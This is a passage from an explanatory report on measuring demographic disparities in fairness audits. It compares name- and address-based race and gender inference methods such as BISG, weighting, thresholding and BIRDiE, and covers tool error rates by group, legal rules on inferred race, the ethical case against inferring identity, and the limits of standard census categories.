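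weighted estimate − true rate = −E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] / P(A = 1)

If members of the group are approved less often than other people with the same name and address, the covariance is negative and the group's estimated approval rate is too high. In the example, the group with 60 percent approval has a covariance of −0.05 and a share of 0.5, so the error is +0.10 and the estimate is 70 percent. Having more applicants wouldn't reduce the error, because the formula doesn't depend on how many there are.

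Weighting therefore understates a gap if members of the disadvantaged group do worse than neighbours with the same surnames, as one would expect if a lender discriminates. Weighting can also overstate a gap, and thresholding behaves differently. Chen and colleagues imagined two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer has the reverse. An analyst who knows only each applicant's neighbourhood estimates the gap in approval rates.

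| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approve disadvantaged applicants 10 points more often than their neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approve disadvantaged applicants 10 points less often than their neighbours | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues. In the second, approval rates are 80 and 70 percent in the richer area and 30 and 20 percent in the poorer one, and the last row swaps the two groups' rates. Thresholding overstates the gap every time because it labels everyone in the richer area as advantaged and everyone in the poorer area as disadvantaged, so it counts the difference between areas as a difference between groups. Weighting is exact if the lender looks only at the neighbourhood. It overstates the gap if the lender favours disadvantaged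 applicants over their neighbours, and understates it if the lender does the opposite.

Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which recorded applicants' race. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 percent made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left without a label from 6.5 to 63 percent. The public data contain no surnames, so the researchers used only the racial mix of each applicant's census tract, which probably made the errors larger than they would be with BISG.

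Thresholding can also understate gaps. Chasalow and colleagues prove that it does so within a single area if surnames have no effect of their own on the outcome, because mislabelling some people mixes the two groups together. Across many areas, this understatement competes with the effect of rich and poor neighbourhoods, so an analyst can't know in advance which way a thresholded estimate will be wrong.

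### Correcting the estimate or setting limits on it

Weighting gives the right answer if race has no connection with the outcome beyond what the proxy captures. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a manager who reads job applications without meeting the applicants. The estimate would be sound if the analyst estimated race from everything the manager saw, including names and addresses. The same is true of a screening program and its inputs. But the analyst would then need to know how race relates to every detail on a résumé, and census tables don't include that information.

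McCartan and colleagues developed a method called BIRDiE that makes a different assumption. It allows race to affect the outcome in any way, but requires that surnames make no difference among people of the same race in the same area. The analyst can then compare surnames with different racial mixes. Suppose 90 percent of people with one surname are Black and 10 percent are White, and the proportions are reversed for another. If the lender approves 62 percent of applicants with the first surname and 78 percent with the second, then

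0.9 × Black rate + 0.1 × White rate = 62

0.1 × Black rate + 0.9 × White rate = 78

The only solution is 60 percent for Black applicants and 80 percent for White ones. Two surnames with different racial mixes are enough to identify this gap, but a single surname held equally by both groups is not. Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so BIRDiE estimates the rates that best fit all the surnames.

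BIRDiE did much better than the older methods on the North Carolina voters. Based on self-reported race, the share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. With the same BISG probabilities, weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, thresholding 32.5 and BIRDiE 48.5. An auditor who used weighting would have missed more than half of the gap, even though the probabilities were reasonably accurate.

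BIRDiE is less suited to testing whether a system discriminates by name, which is one of the main questions in fairness testing. If a screener rejects applicants because their surnames sound Black, surnames affect the outcome directly and the method's assumption fails. Differences within a broad racial category can also violate it, for instance if Indian and Vietnamese Americans have different surnames and different incomes. McCartan and colleagues suggest checking whether the result changes when the analyst also accounts for the ethnic origin of each surname. The method is better suited to a system like pymetrics' games, whose models did not take names as input. But only 16 percent of applicants in that data gave the United States as their country, and US census tables provide little information about the surnames of the rest.

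Kallus and colleagues avoid such assumptions altogether. They show that names and addresses alone can't determine a disparity unless they predict either race or the outcome perfectly. Instead of a single figure, they calculate the range of gaps that fit the data. If *p* is the share of people with a given proxy who are Black, and *q* is the share whom the lender approves, then the share who are both Black and approved must lie between

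max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

For the surname shared equally by two groups, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.7, so between 20 and 50 percent of applicants are both Black and approved. Since half the applicants are Black, their approval rate could be from 40 to 100 percent. The gap between the two groups' approval rates could be as large as 60 points in either direction.

More distinctive names narrow the range of possible approval rates. If 95 percent of applicants with a surname are Black and the lender approves 60 percent of all applicants with that surname, the approval rate for the Black applicants among them must lie between about 58 and 63 percent. But this range applies only to that surname, and most Black Americans have less distinctive surnames.

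Kallus and colleagues applied their method to 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies. The ranges contained the true gaps but were wide, and none ruled out a gap of zero. In a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race much better, the ranges were narrow. Kallus and colleagues consider any single estimate "spurious" without further assumptions. The warning is fair, but an auditor who reports only a range that includes zero may leave a regulator unable to act. It makes sense to report the BIRDiE estimate alongside the range, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the assumption about surnames.

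### Rules on inferred race

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits that compare how often hiring tools select people of each race and sex. In 2023 guidance, the city agency that enforces the law told auditors not to use inferred or imputed race. If an employer has too little reported data, the auditor may use test data instead. The ban on inferred race protects applicants from wrong labels, but it means an audit can't measure how a tool treats the real applicants who didn't report their race. Bommasani and colleagues, who found the gaps at pymetrics by examining each position separately, criticise the guidance because it doesn't specify whether auditors should do the same. They also note that employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them.

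Colorado's insurance regulator took the opposite approach in a draft rule from September 2023. Under the draft, life insurers would use BIFSG to estimate applicants' race and then test their underwriting for differences between groups. Insurers seldom ask for race, so a ban on inference would leave them with almost no data for such tests. But the results in North Carolina show that the rule has to specify how to calculate the gap as well as how to estimate race, because an insurer could pass with weighting and fail with BIRDiE on the same data.

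US lending regulators once relied heavily on BISG. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it to support a $98 million case against Ally, a car lender, according to Chen and colleagues. Critics objected that the method exaggerated racial gaps, which prompted Chen and colleagues to study its errors. Federal policy has since turned against this kind of enforcement. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, targets *disparate-impact liability*, which holds organisations responsible for policies that harm one group more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. In November 2025 the bureau proposed removing this liability from its rules on equal credit. BISG can help show unequal outcomes but not intent, so the change would make it much less useful in federal lending cases. Lenders could still use it to check their own decisions.

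In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive traits such as race also covers information that reveals them indirectly. An auditor who infers ethnicity from surnames therefore probably needs a legal exemption. The EU's AI Act has one for providers of high-risk systems, who may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues think hiring systems like the one they studied probably count as high-risk.

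Even with permission, an auditor in a country that collects no racial statistics, such as France, lacks the data BISG needs. Chasalow and colleagues offer a version of their method that needs only lists of names, but it assumes that nobody outside a group has a surname on that group's list. They tested this assumption on the 1900 US census, using a list of Chinese surnames generated by a language model, and found that 81 percent of the people with those surnames were not Chinese.

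## Whose names are misread, and the case against inferring identity

Accuracy figures for name-based inference are usually calculated over a whole dataset, so a tool can be right about 95 percent of people and still be wrong about nearly half of one group. Some critics conclude from such errors that researchers should never infer a real person's identity from a name.

### Which groups the tools misread

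Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, measured the errors by asking people about themselves. They emailed 139,882 authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 took a survey about their gender, race and other characteristics. The researchers then ran the authors' published names through four tools that guess gender and four that guess race or ethnicity. They had expected this check to fill a paragraph in another paper, according to their own summary, *What's in a Name?*

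The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, misclassified 4.6 percent of the authors. Error rates for the race tools ranged from 14 to 53 percent, even though the researchers counted a guess as right if it matched any of the groups a person had chosen. Gautam and colleagues cite this study for error rates of up to 86 percent, but 86 percent is the best race tool's accuracy.

That tool, predictrace, mislabelled fewer than 10 percent of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors. Its error rates ranged from 55 to 80 percent for authors who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African, and for those who described their race as "other".

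Genderize.io's errors were uneven too. It *misgendered* women (gave them a gender they don't identify with) 3.5 times as often as men.

| Authors | Misgendered by genderize.io |
|---|---|
| All | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

Genderize.io labels people only as male or female, so it is always wrong about non-binary people, who made up 92 percent of the transgender authors it misgendered. It misgendered only 8 percent of transgender men, probably because many transgender people choose a name that expresses their gender.

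Better tuning doesn't solve this problem. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used a name tool that correctly classified 98 percent of the men and women in a survey of computer science faculty. When the researchers set stricter cut-offs and passed unclear names to human coders, the name step misclassified none of those men and women. It still misclassified all 15 non-binary respondents. The coders recognised three of the 15 as non-binary, but the procedure had already assigned those three a gender from their names.

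More data can't always help, because some names lose information before a tool receives them. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of 张伟 and 张薇, a masculine and a feminine Chinese name that both become "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters. Race is difficult to infer because many Black and White Americans have the same names, a legacy of slavery.

Only 14 percent of the authors responded to the survey, so its overall error rates may not describe all authors. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to generalize better to other populations, and a later study of marathon runners supports this expectation.

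### Gender tools on marathon runners

Most earlier tests of gender tools checked a tool's guess against another guess. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) tested five tools on 7,076 author names, which people had labelled by looking up each author's photographs, pronouns and web pages, not by asking the author. The study usefully distinguishes *misclassification*, where a tool gives the wrong label, from *non-classification*, where it gives none. A tool can look very accurate if it skips the hard names. The three best tools misclassified fewer than 2 percent of names when allowed to leave up to a quarter unlabelled.

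*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) used marathon results instead, because runners report their own gender when they register. Its sample was 11,999 of the fastest women and men from 2025 races in New York, Berlin, Paris, Shanghai, Tokyo and the United Arab Emirates. The table shows how often each tool gave the wrong gender or none when it was not given the runner's nationality.

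| Tool | All runners | Europeans | Asians |
|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 4.8% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Genderize.io | 8.0% | 2.4% | 17.3% |
| Gender API | 8.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers had decided in advance to call a tool accurate if its error rate was below 10 percent. All three passed overall, but none would have passed on the Asian runners alone. For Chinese runners, the error rates were between 23 and 28 percent. Genderize.io misclassified 26 percent of them, close to the 28 percent average of its error rates for Chinese women and men in Lockhart and colleagues' survey, which covered a very different group of people.

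Gender API labelled 12.1 percent of the women as men but 4.7 percent of the men as women, so a study that relied on it would count too few women. The test sample contained only runners listed as female or male, so the error rates leave out non-binary people.

NamSor also predicts people's country of origin, with similarly uneven results. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* reports that it recognised most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names, but did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian ones and failed to recognise names from several countries, mainly in Latin America.

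### Two ways to handle an unclear name

When a name is ambiguous, a researcher who wants one label per person can either give everyone with that name the more common label or leave them all out. Suppose a study includes 1,000 people who share an ambiguous name, 600 of them women and 400 men, and 1,000 people with unambiguous names, 300 of them women. The true share of women is 45 percent.

| Method | Women counted | People counted | Estimated share |
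|---|---|---|---|
| Label everyone with the shared name a woman | 1,300 | 2,000 | 65% |
| Drop the shared name | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Count each person with the name as 0.6 of a woman | 900 | 2,000 | 45% |

The first method misreads all 400 men with the name. The second misreads nobody, but it removes 1,000 people from the study, including two thirds of the women. Weighting, in the last row, gives the right total if the 60 percent figure holds for the people in this study. If only 400 of the 1,000 were women, the true share of women would be 35 percent, but weighting would still give 45 percent.

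Stricter confidence cut-offs reduce wrong labels but leave more people unlabelled. When Sebo and colleagues kept only the guesses in which NamSor was at least 90 percent confident, misclassification fell from 4.8 to 1.1 percent of labelled names, but about 21 percent of runners no longer had a label. If unclear names are more common in some groups, those groups shrink or disappear from the results.

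In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022) found this effect among 1.6 million scientific authors in the United States. With a 90 percent cut-off, an author called Washington counts as Black, but an author called Lee is excluded. Few Black Americans have a surname as distinctive as Washington, so every method that used this cut-off severely undercounted Black authors, and most overcounted White ones.

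The researchers recommend weighting, which they call fractional counting. But they had no self-reports of race and judged the cut-offs against the weighted count, which is itself an estimate. Weighting assumes that authors called Johnson have the same racial mix as all Americans called Johnson. If Black Johnsons are less likely than White Johnsons to become scientists, weighting overcounts Black authors. The study shows that cut-offs remove Black authors from the data, but it can't establish how many Black authors there are.

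### The argument against inferring identity

Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to infer a real person's identity from a name. They object to estimating totals this way as well as to labelling individuals, so in their view researchers can't use a list of authors' names to work out how many women publish in a field and would have to ask the authors.

They have no such objection to studying what language models associate with names, or how people perceive them. They call tests with invented people "marginally acceptable". Such tests don't misgender anyone, but do reinforce the belief that a name reveals who someone is.

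Their argument combines claims about accuracy with claims about harm, and each needs its own answer.

**Nobody can know the error without asking.** Only people themselves can say how they identify, and a survey of one population doesn't give the error rate for another. Lockhart and colleagues illustrate the problem with the name Leslie. If 77 percent of Leslies in a tool's data are women, the tool gives every new Leslie a 77 percent chance of being one. But women make up 83 percent of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender, and only 33 percent of its section on mathematical sociology. If the tool's data are half women, and people called Leslie choose their fields as others of their gender do, then

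odds that a Leslie is a woman = (77 / 23) × (women in the section / men in the section)

This gives a 94 percent chance in the first section and 62 percent in the second. The tool would undercount women in one section and overcount them in the other.

The best reply is that a researcher can ask some of the people and correct the total. Lockhart and colleagues' survey made this possible for the authors they studied. Some conclusions also hold for any plausible error in the labels. *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (Mohammad, 2020) estimated the share of papers on language technology from 1965 to 2019 that had women as first authors. It assigned gender using an earlier, hand-checked list of authors and using first names that belong to one gender at least 95 percent of the time. Women were first authors of 29 percent of the 37,297 papers whose first author could be labeled.

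Another 7,597 papers had no label. If women were the first authors of all of them, women's share would be 41 percent, and if men were, it would be 24 percent. Women were therefore a minority of first authors either way, as long as most of the labels are right. Mohammad's other finding, that women's share has not risen since the mid-2000s, is less secure, because the proportion of authors without a label grew steadily and could hide a real change.

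**The errors fall on people who are already marginalised.** The evidence for this is strong, and reporting only totals doesn't solve the problem. Suppose genderize.io labels 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men with the error rates from Lockhart and colleagues' survey. It labels 57 of the women correctly and 13 of the men as women, so it reports 70 women and 130 men. These totals identify no individual, but they undercount Chinese women by 30.

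Researchers can limit a study to groups that names identify well. Lockhart and colleagues approve of a study of journal decisions that compared East Asian names with British-origin ones and did not try to separate Black authors from White ones. This avoids false claims, but the study can't measure discrimination against Black authors. Extending it to women would have raised the problem of inferring gender from Chinese names again.

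**Misreading someone is a harm in itself.** According to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), misgendering a transgender man or woman denies that they belong to the gender they identify with, while misgendering a non-binary person erases their gender and forces them into one of two others. *Nonbinary Systems* (2020), by planetary scientists, objects that researchers studying gender in their field either assign non-binary people the wrong gender or discard them. Lockhart and colleagues cite evidence that people find misgendering by an algorithm more harmful than misgendering by a person.

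Some practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed suggested that estimates for a whole group, such as the percentage of women in a dataset, might avoid the indignity of classifying individuals. This answers part of the objection well, because a person is not insulted by a wrong gender label that nobody, including them, sees or uses. But a total that counts only women and men still leaves out non-binary people.

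Dong and Wang argue that a gender prediction can be morally illegitimate and still yield a statistically valid measurement. They call a prediction *illegitimate* if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they think every gender prediction does so to some degree, even a correct one. They borrow the writer Julia Serano's distinction between *traditional sexism*, which targets women and femininity, and *oppositional sexism*, which targets people who depart from gender norms. Inferred gender can help measure the first but is unsuited to measuring the second, and using it can add to the harm.

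Dong and Wang accept nearly all of the moral criticism. They reject only the inference that because a guess about someone's identity has no authority over who they are, it can't tell us anything about discrimination.

**Published tools and labels can serve other purposes.** In 2012, two researchers published a list of language technology authors, each labeled male or female, which Mohammad used in 2020. According to Gautam and colleagues, the list misgenders some scientists and *deadnames* others, using names they gave up when they transitioned. They also warn that governments can use classifiers to find members of persecuted ethnic or religious groups. Dong and Wang note that BISG, developed to study unequal healthcare, can also be used to target advertising at individuals.

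An organisation can restrict who sees its guesses about people's identity. At the American lenders in Andrus and colleagues' interviews, compliance teams tested models for racial disparities, and the people who built the models never saw anyone's inferred race. This makes misuse within the company harder, but it can leave the engineers unaware of their models' effects.

Kozlowski and colleagues offer a technical safeguard, weighting, which they argue can't identify an individual author's race because it gives each person a set of probabilities instead of a label. Anyone with the probabilities can still pick the highest one. Both safeguards protect a particular dataset, but they don't stop someone else from using a published method for surveillance.

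### When perception is the right thing to measure

Another reply is that discrimination often depends on a person's perceived group. Someone who takes a non-binary person for a woman may harass that person as a woman. In résumé screening, the perception comes from the name, so a guess based on the name may be the right measure.

Gautam and colleagues largely accept this, since they allow studies of perception. Studying perception requires different data from what most gender tools use. Birth records show the sex assigned to babies with a particular name, not the gender a recruiter infers from it. Dong and Wang recommend asking people similar to the decision-makers, such as recruiters, what gender they infer from each name.

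Perceived gender is also relevant to citations, where Mohammad found a gap. Papers with women as first authors received 37.6 citations on average, compared with 50.4 for those with men, and men's papers still received more among authors with similar experience. The gap alone doesn't show that perceived gender influenced whom scholars cite. The medians were much closer, at 11 for women and 13 for men, which suggests that a few very highly cited papers by men account for much of the gap.

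Measuring perceived race still raises the problem of labelling people. One consultant told Andrus and colleagues about a company that wanted to know whether its users treated each other differently by race. Perceived race was the right thing to measure, but the company would have had to guess the race of everyone on its service.

### What refusing to estimate costs

Gautam and colleagues argue that researchers should be willing to abandon a study, and that fairness doesn't excuse misrepresenting people who are already marginalised. Lockhart and colleagues also list refusal among their principles. They point out that researchers seldom guess sexuality or disability from names, although that information would be useful too.

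But refusing to infer identity has a downside, and it doesn't always fall on the institution under study. Practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that collecting demographic data could expose a company to lawsuits if it found discrimination and had no plan to fix it. Companies under no outside pressure often found it easier not to collect the data. Andrus and colleagues conclude that "often the safest move is to simply not act". If outsiders also refuse to estimate people's demographics, such a company has little reason to change.

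Dong and Wang add that people can use demands for statistical rigour as a political weapon, citing the campaign against the US consumer finance regulator's use of BISG in car lending. The critics' statistical objections had merit, but treating all inferred data as invalid would have ended the regulator's inquiry whether or not the lenders had discriminated.

The drawbacks of refusing to infer identity justify an estimate only under certain conditions. Dong and Wang require the estimate to bring a benefit that no reasonable alternative could achieve, and they don't count a measurement as a benefit if nobody acts on it. A company that infers its users' race, finds a gap and does nothing about it has taken the risks of inference without helping anyone.

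### Which uses the replies can defend

The replies are strongest for historical totals. Nobody can now survey everyone who has written a paper on language technology since 1965, and Mohammad's main result holds even under extreme assumptions about the missing names. Gök and Macmillan defend their totals for British research communities on similar grounds. Such studies should still say that they can't count non-binary people, and they shouldn't report separate figures for groups whose names the tools often misread.

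Audits of racial gaps in lending are harder to judge. When the law prevents a lender from asking about race, not knowing it can leave serious discrimination undetected, and an auditor can publish totals without labelling individual borrowers. This argument for inferring race holds only for groups that the method can detect. Kozlowski and colleagues left out Native Americans and people of more than one race because their estimates for these groups were too weak. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which official datasets misclassified over 80 percent of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Those datasets had assigned race in several ways, including by inference, so the errors can't all be attributed to names. But an audit that relied on such labels could easily miss discrimination against Native Americans.

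None of the replies justifies labelling individuals when someone could ask them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that some AI recruitment tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their applications, sometimes from the name alone. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* concluded that the guesses were too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively, and that providers often made them without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. The ICO (2024) told the providers to collect accurate information from the candidates instead. Some applicants will decline to answer, but they are already filling in a form, and a voluntary question lets them decide what to disclose.

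## What standard categories of race and gender leave out

Asking candidates their race is better than guessing it from their names, but someone still has to decide which answers to offer. A Lebanese American or a non-binary applicant may find no option that fits. *Standard categories* are the fixed lists of race, ethnicity and sex used in censuses, employment reports and most bias audits. Name-based methods also depend on these categories, because a tester has to choose the groups before sorting names into them.

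### Where the American list comes from

The usual American list of racial and ethnic categories comes from Directive No. 15, a 1977 rule from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It gave federal agencies five groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic Whites, and Hispanics. The directive is meant to keep data comparable across federal datasets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). In 1997 OMB separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, made Hispanic an ethnicity rather than a race, and let people report more than one race.

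The census has also changed how it assigns people to groups. Interviewers used to record the race they perceived, but the 1960 census asked people to identify their own race (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019, *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*).

OMB (2024) replaced its 1997 rules with a standard that combines the questions about race and Hispanic ethnicity into one, adds a Middle Eastern or North African category, and requires more detailed data, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*. The combined question matches the way many people see themselves. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys suggesting that two thirds of Hispanic Americans consider being Hispanic part of their racial background.

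The 1997 rules counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026) estimates that between 3.1 and 5.2 million of them lived in the United States in 2024, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language. The average for a large group can hide unequal treatment of a group this small. Suppose 2 percent of a company's White applicants are of Middle Eastern origin, and the company interviews 30 percent of them but 50 percent of its other White applicants. The interview rate for all White applicants is then 49.6 percent, so an auditor looking at that rate would not notice the gap.

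The revision is still in effect, but OMB has twice postponed the deadline for large agencies to submit plans for adopting it, first from September 2025 to March 2026 (OMB, 2025) and then to March 2027 (OMB, 2026). Agencies have until September 2029 to change their surveys and forms, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. The Census Bureau has also dropped the new standards from its 2027 American Community Survey, a large yearly sample of households. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* describes this as scrapping the directive, but OMB has not withdrawn it. For now, an auditor who combines two datasets may find the same Lebanese American listed as White in one and as Middle Eastern in the other.

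The census has recorded race in some form since 1790, but in September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports the bureau's argument that a shorter form could encourage more people to respond. The bureau could still get data on race from government records and other surveys. Civil rights advocates object that the government, rather than respondents, would then have more say over what race people are. The proposal drew nearly 150,000 comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). It may not survive. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) points out that Congress has final authority over the census and that a new administration could reverse the plan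 in 2029.

The change would also affect BISG, which relies on census figures. Without a race question in 2030, analysts might have to keep using older figures or use new ones based on government records instead of people's own answers.

### How employers and auditors inherit the list

Directive No. 15 binds only federal agencies, but its categories soon spread to schools, nonprofits and many large companies. Federal contractors used them to classify applicants and employees and to check for discrimination, according to JD Supra's *OMB Announced Finalized Overhaul to Federal Race & Ethnicity Data Collection Standards* (2024). Large employers have long reported the race and sex of their workforce to the government on the EEO-1 form, which follows the 1997 rules and lists two sexes.

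New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 form. Auditors must compare races, sexes, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women with White men. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. An audit can therefore comply with the law while counting a Lebanese applicant as White, omitting Native Americans, and reporting no figure for non-binary people.

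Researchers also reuse racial categories from existing records without knowing how people were classified. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Hundreds of research papers have since cited the analysis. The data on defendants' race came from sheriff's office records in Broward County, Florida, which listed Hispanic as a race. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county classified people. Police elsewhere may record a person's own answer or an officer's impression, and records in the same jurisdiction can list the same person under different races.

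### Whether measuring race reinforces it

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue that race is a ranking that governments and institutions imposed on people, and that treating it as a neutral fact about each person hides this. In 1790 Congress allowed only "free white" immigrants to become citizens. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to a Japanese man because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused an Indian man who did count as Caucasian because he was not White. When civil rights laws later prohibited discrimination, they used categories that earlier laws had created to exclude people.

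They describe a cycle in which society assigns people to racial categories that affect where they live, study and work. The separated groups then get unequal opportunities and outcomes, and those outcomes shape what people take the categories to mean. Designers of AI systems therefore face a dilemma, because a system that ignores race will learn the existing inequality from its data, while one that uses racial labels to correct the inequality treats the labels as natural facts and so helps to preserve them.

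The danger of ignoring race is well established. COMPAS did not use race as an input, yet its errors differed by race. The extent to which using racial labels preserves inequality is much less clear. Benthall and Haynes argue that it does, but they rely on history and social theory and do not measure the effects of fairness tests. A table of interview rates by race probably does little to sustain racial divisions compared with segregated housing. Their objection is stronger against a system that uses racial labels to decide what individuals receive than against an audit that uses them only to count the results.

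They also recommend noting who assigned each racial label in a dataset, when, and under what circumstances. This recommendation holds even if the larger argument is wrong. For a list of names, it would mean recording who judged the names to be Black or White, and in what year.

### Several things called race

Hanna and colleagues argue that "race" refers to several things, and that researchers should say which one they are measuring. The table lists the main ones, which Hanna and colleagues adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth.

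| Meaning of race | How to measure it | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| How people identify in their own words | Open-ended question | Voting, social networks |
| The box they tick on a form | Multiple-choice question | Population change, rates of disease |
| What others see at first sight | An interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling |
| What others infer from interaction, including accent or surname | An interviewer's later judgement | Discrimination in work and housing |
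| What people think others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance, such as skin colour | A rating or measurement | Discrimination, health care, criminal justice |

A name cue belongs in the fourth row, so it suits a test of hiring or housing better than a study of racial profiling by police, who usually see a face first.

Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more than one measure of race where possible, because the choice of measure can change the result. They cite a study by Howell and Emerson that used five measures of race to predict inequality and got different results with each.

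People's answers also change over time. Between the 1991 and 2001 censuses in the United Kingdom, 23 percent of people in the "Caribbean" and "African" groups switched categories, according to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*, a comment published in July 2026. People who identified as White rarely switched. In hospital records, patients of mixed White and Black African background who were admitted several times had a 70 percent chance of getting the same label each time, compared with 95 percent for White British patients. If an auditor compares two years of data like this, some of the change in a group's results may come from people moving into or out of the group.

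Some of these changes in racial classification may result from the inequality under study. Saperstein and Penner found that Americans who lost a job or went to prison became less likely to be classified as White, although critics attribute this to measurement error. If the finding is right, part of the apparent effect of race on employment arises because losing a job changes how a person's race is recorded.

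Hanna and colleagues mainly ask researchers to state in every study whether they mean self-identified or perceived race. This takes little effort and would make many of the disputes over name-based methods easier to settle. They also criticize fairness rules that require some statistic, such as the approval rate, to be equal for every group, because these rules treat groups as interchangeable even though their histories and circumstances differ. That is a fair criticism of equal rates as a definition of justice, but an auditor can still use unequal rates as a reason to investigate.

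### The same few datasets

A researcher who accepts all this may still have little data to choose from. Field and colleagues reviewed 79 papers about race in language technology and found that many relied on the same few sources:

- Eleven used lists of names from earlier studies, including those by Sweeney and by Caliskan and colleagues.
- Ten put phrases such as "Black woman" into template sentences.
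- Nine used a collection of tweets, or the program behind it, that estimates how closely the language matches that of each census group. Its creators did not intend it to infer anyone's race.

None of these sources records how people identify. Many papers also used US census categories without explaining why, even though ideas of race differ between countries.

When researchers reuse a list of names, information about how the names were chosen can get lost. Some of the names in Caliskan and colleagues' test come from a 1998 psychology experiment, for which introductory psychology students judged which names sounded White or Black. Caliskan and colleagues dropped some of the Black names because they were too rare in the training text. Later papers reused the shortened list without mentioning the missing names. Such a test shows only whether a model evenly treats names that were familiar to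 a group of students in the 1990s and common enough on the web.

Field and colleagues found no papers about race in machine translation, although another review had found eight about other kinds of bias there. Nearly all the papers in their review studied race or gender but not both, so these papers could not show how a system treats Black women in particular. Newer name-swap tests such as AgentFairBench combine race and gender, but AgentFairBench covers only three racial groups.

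### Two fixed genders

Research on gender has a similar problem with its categories. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined studies of software that guesses people's gender from photographs or video, and found that the researchers consistently treated gender as binary, unchanging and visible from the outside. Software built this way has no correct answer for a non-binary person, and it can classify a transgender woman as a man regardless of how she identifies. Tools that guess gender from names rest on the same assumptions, except that gender is taken to be evident from a name instead of a face.

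Even researchers who question racial categories may keep the usual gender ones. In *Gender Shades*, a 2018 test of face-analysis software, Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin tone because they considered racial labels too unstable, but they still divided everyone into men and women.

For *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues asked non-binary people how language technology harms them. They also examined GloVe, the word embedding that Caliskan and colleagues had tested, and BERT, an early language model. Both had learned little about how people use pronouns such as "xe" and "ze", because these are so rare in the training text. Adding a third gender category to an audit wouldn't improve how the systems handle these pronouns. Today's models are far more capable, so the result may not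 apply to them.

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, reviewed nearly 200 articles on gender bias in language technology. Most did not define gender, even when they carefully defined bias. Many confused a person's body, their social gender and the grammatical gender of words. Later articles more often acknowledged that gender is complicated, but few changed their methods to match.

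The large name-swap tests of 2026 still compare men's names with women's, which leaves out non-binary people. To find out how a model treats non-binary people, a tester has to state their gender or pronouns. Adding neutral names would not be enough, because most people called Alex or Jordan are men or women, so a reader has no reason to take such a name as a sign that someone is non-binary.

### What a broad category can hide

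Suppose 1,000 applicants share one racial category but belong to two subgroups of different sizes. A hiring tool selects 60 percent of the larger subgroup and 30 percent of the smaller one.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| Smaller group | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Whole category | 1,000 | 510 | 51% |
| Comparison group | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

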